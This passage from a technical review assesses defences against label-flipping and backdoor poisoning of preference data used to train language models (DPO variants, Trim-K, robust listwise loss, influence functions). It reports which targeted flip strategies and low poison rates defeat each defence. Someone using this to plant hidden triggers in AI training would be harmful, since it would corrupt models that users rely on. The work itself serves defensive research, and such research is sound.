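Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels, because the terms in ℓ(−z) cancel.

The table covers a single kind of comparison, in which the better response wins 75% of honest labels. It shows the reward gap after an attacker or random errors flip 30% of the labels.

| Labels | Share won by the better response | Gap, ordinary DPO | Gap, corrected for 30% noise |
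|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 1.10 | not needed |
| Random flips | 60% | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Flips chosen to hurt the better response | 45% | −0.20 | −0.51 |

The correction multiplies the distance between the observed share and one half by 2.5. This restores a majority that random errors have weakened, but it also enlarges a majority that an attacker has created.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and a log-linear DPO policy with 384 features. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. One attack flipped the pairs with the longest feature differences. Another chose flips to push training towards the opposite of what the policy would learn from honest labels. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better and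 0 means the two policies are identical.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Longest differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
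| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. DR-DPO also failed against the targeted attack. It gives less weight to labels that the model fits poorly, which makes sense if those labels are mistakes. But once the model has started to fit the attacker's labels, it fits the honest labels poorly, so DR-DPO gives the honest labels less weight.

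WDPO allows for a shift in the data distribution by penalising strong dependence on the features. It looks stable because its results hardly vary, but even on clean data it ended almost as far from the ordinary DPO policy as it did under attack.

### Removing the comparisons with the largest possible effect

Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K as a defence against chosen flips. It relies on the earlier result that reversing a label shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by βv. The developer can compute the length of this shift without knowing whether the label is false. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest shifts, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

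The defence removes honest labels along with false ones, and the guarantee accounts for both. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the j-th greatest length. For any attack with at most K flips, the gradient differs from the clean one by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first term covers the information lost when trimming removes honest pairs, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss curves upwards, we can derive a limit on how much the weights change.

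Without a defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$. This is never larger than the bound with trimming, so the bound doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have length 2, the rest have length 0.1, and K is 100. The bound is 0.020 without trimming and 0.022 with it. A sharper version of the theorem, which uses the actual loss of honest information instead of its upper limit, can favour trimming, but a developer would need clean labels to calculate it.

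In the experiments, Trim-K did well when the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest differences, which is the easiest possible test for it. It removed exactly the flipped pairs and reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than ordinary DPO.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model helped much more. Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it a little further, to 0.118. But the penalty may work mainly by preventing the model from learning much. The reference model was halfway between the clean solution and the attack's target, which were 40.3 apart, so it was about 20.2 from the clean solution. After training with Trim-K and the penalty, the weights were 21.2 from the clean solution,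 slightly farther than with no training at all.

The defence also works poorly at low poison rates. Yang and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in smaller tests with 6,000 comparisons. With 5% flipped, ordinary DPO diverged from the clean policy by 0.010 to 0.015 on three datasets, while Trim-K with the penalty diverged by 0.024 to 0.039, so the penalty did more harm than the attack. Trim-K with the penalty clearly beat ordinary DPO at 20% and 30%, but most of the attacks on language models described earlier used 10% or less.

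A preliminary test replaced the linear scores with a neural network with eight hidden units, which took frozen text features as input. The gradient shifts then changed during training, so the proofs no longer applied. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Recomputing the lengths every 500 steps reduced the 0.115 to 0.106. This suggests that the approach can work without linear scores, but the network was tiny compared with a reward model.

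### Training against the worst ranking

A defence can also allow for errors in a k-way label without breaking it into pairs. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that an adversary may replace each ranking with a different one with probability ρ. They then minimise

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\ell_{\mathrm{PL}},$$

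where $\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood under Plackett–Luce. There is no need to search all the possible rankings, because the worst one always puts the model's current scores in ascending order. At each choice, the loss includes the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the responses still available. Putting the best-scored response last keeps it in every sum, which makes the loss as large as possible.

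For example, if A, B and C have Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.97, and the worst ranking, C, B, A, has a loss of 3.04. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss for the observed ranking A, B, C is 1.17.

The extra term pulls the scores together, whichever labels are false. If one of two responses wins a share q of the labels, where q is above one half, the robust loss fits a win rate of (1−ρ)q, or one half if that is larger. With ρ = 0.1, an honest share of 75% gives a fitted win rate of 67.5%, and the score gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.73. An attacker with a majority below about 55.6% achieves only a tie. But in Rando and Tramèr's attack, the attacker supplied all the pairs with the trigger, and the harmful response would win about 75% of them. The robust loss would reduce the harmful response's lead from 1.10 to 0.73 without reversing it.

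The theoretical guarantee is about optimisation. With log-linear scores and fixed lists, the robust loss is convex, and stochastic training gets within η of its minimum after on the order of 1/η² samples. The theorem doesn't bound how far the rewards at that minimum are from the true rewards.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. They corrupted some of the training rankings by swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, or by promoting a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the 8B model's rankings and clean rankings not used in training.

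| Corrupted training rankings | Ordinary DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40%, near-ties swapped | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All, near-ties swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40%, lower response promoted | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All, lower response promoted | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

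With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss was slightly worse than plain Plackett–Luce on clean data and slightly better on all the corrupted data. With ρ = 0.10, it was worse on all the data. The only sizeable gain came when every training ranking was false, and no method was accurate in that case. The table gives no range across repeated runs, so gains of 0.005 to 0.008 may be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who chooses which rankings to corrupt.

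Keeping the whole ranking helped more than the robust term did. When every ranking had a false winner, Plackett–Luce reached 0.103 and ordinary DPO 0.039. This agrees with the earlier calculation that Plackett–Luce limits the effect of a false promotion. However, the DPO baseline used one chosen and one rejected response per prompt instead of full breaking, so a false winner corrupted the prompt's only label.

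In a separate experiment, the language model wrote its own responses and a frozen reward model ranked them, so the robust term was meant to protect against the reward model's errors. With four responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 23.8% of the time without the robust term, 24.2% with ρ = 0.02, 28.9% with ρ = 0.05, and 25.8% with ρ = 0.10. The benefit therefore depends on tuning ρ, which is harder for a developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned.

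### Learning nothing from suspect evidence

Corruption-robust offline learning, which Mandal and colleagues applied to human preferences in 2024, is more cautious. The developer assumes an attacker may have altered up to a certain share of the comparisons, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all the reward functions that could be correct under that assumption.

In the linear example of a trigger, suppose the developer allows for 212 false pairs, as many as in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack. All the pairs with the trigger could then be false, so the trigger could have any effect on the reward. If results are measured relative to the reference model, any change in behaviour on prompts with the trigger could be arbitrarily bad. The safest policy is therefore to keep the reference model's behaviour on those prompts.

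This inference assumes that the trigger is already one of the features. The method would also learn nothing about any honest topic with 212 or fewer comparisons, because it can't distinguish a rare topic from a trigger.

### Defences tested on poisoned reward models

Few of these methods have been tested against an attack on a full-sized neural reward model. Wu, Wang and colleagues flipped labels to promote and demote single responses. They also tried several existing defences against other kinds of data poisoning, which helped little at best.

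The evidence for influence functions is better. In the experiments by Min and colleagues described earlier, they scored a planted false label higher than an unaltered one 80% of the time at best.

Even 80% is too low to clean a dataset in which few pairs are poisoned. Suppose the scores of true and false labels follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the developer sets a cut-off that removes 5% of the honest pairs. If 212 of 42,500 pairs are poisoned, this cut-off would remove about 2,100 honest pairs and only about 70 poisoned ones. Influence scores are more useful for deciding which labels people should check first.

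The table compares the methods by what they need and how researchers have tested them.

| Method | Unit protected | Required overlap | Corruption assumed | Tested on a neural reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle filter | Compared pairs | Many votes per pair, and pairs that form cycles | Any change to a small share of the pairs at each item | No |
| Voter filter | Annotators | Large panels that judge the same items | Any votes from a hostile minority | No |
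| Downward Merge | Rankings | Several rankings of the same list | Any change to a share of the rankings | No |
| CoarsenRank | Rankings | Items that appear in many rankings | Unspecified mismatch with the model | No |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Pairs | None, but needs the flip rate | Random flips | No, log-linear DPO in the attacks above |
| Trim-K with a penalty | Pairs | None, but needs a limit on the number of flips | Any flips up to that limit | No, log-linear DPO and a very small network |
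| Robust listwise loss | Rankings | None | A different ranking with probability ρ | No, language models trained directly on rankings |
| Influence functions | Pairs | None, but needs trusted comparisons | False labels that conflict with the trusted ones | Yes, with planted false labels |
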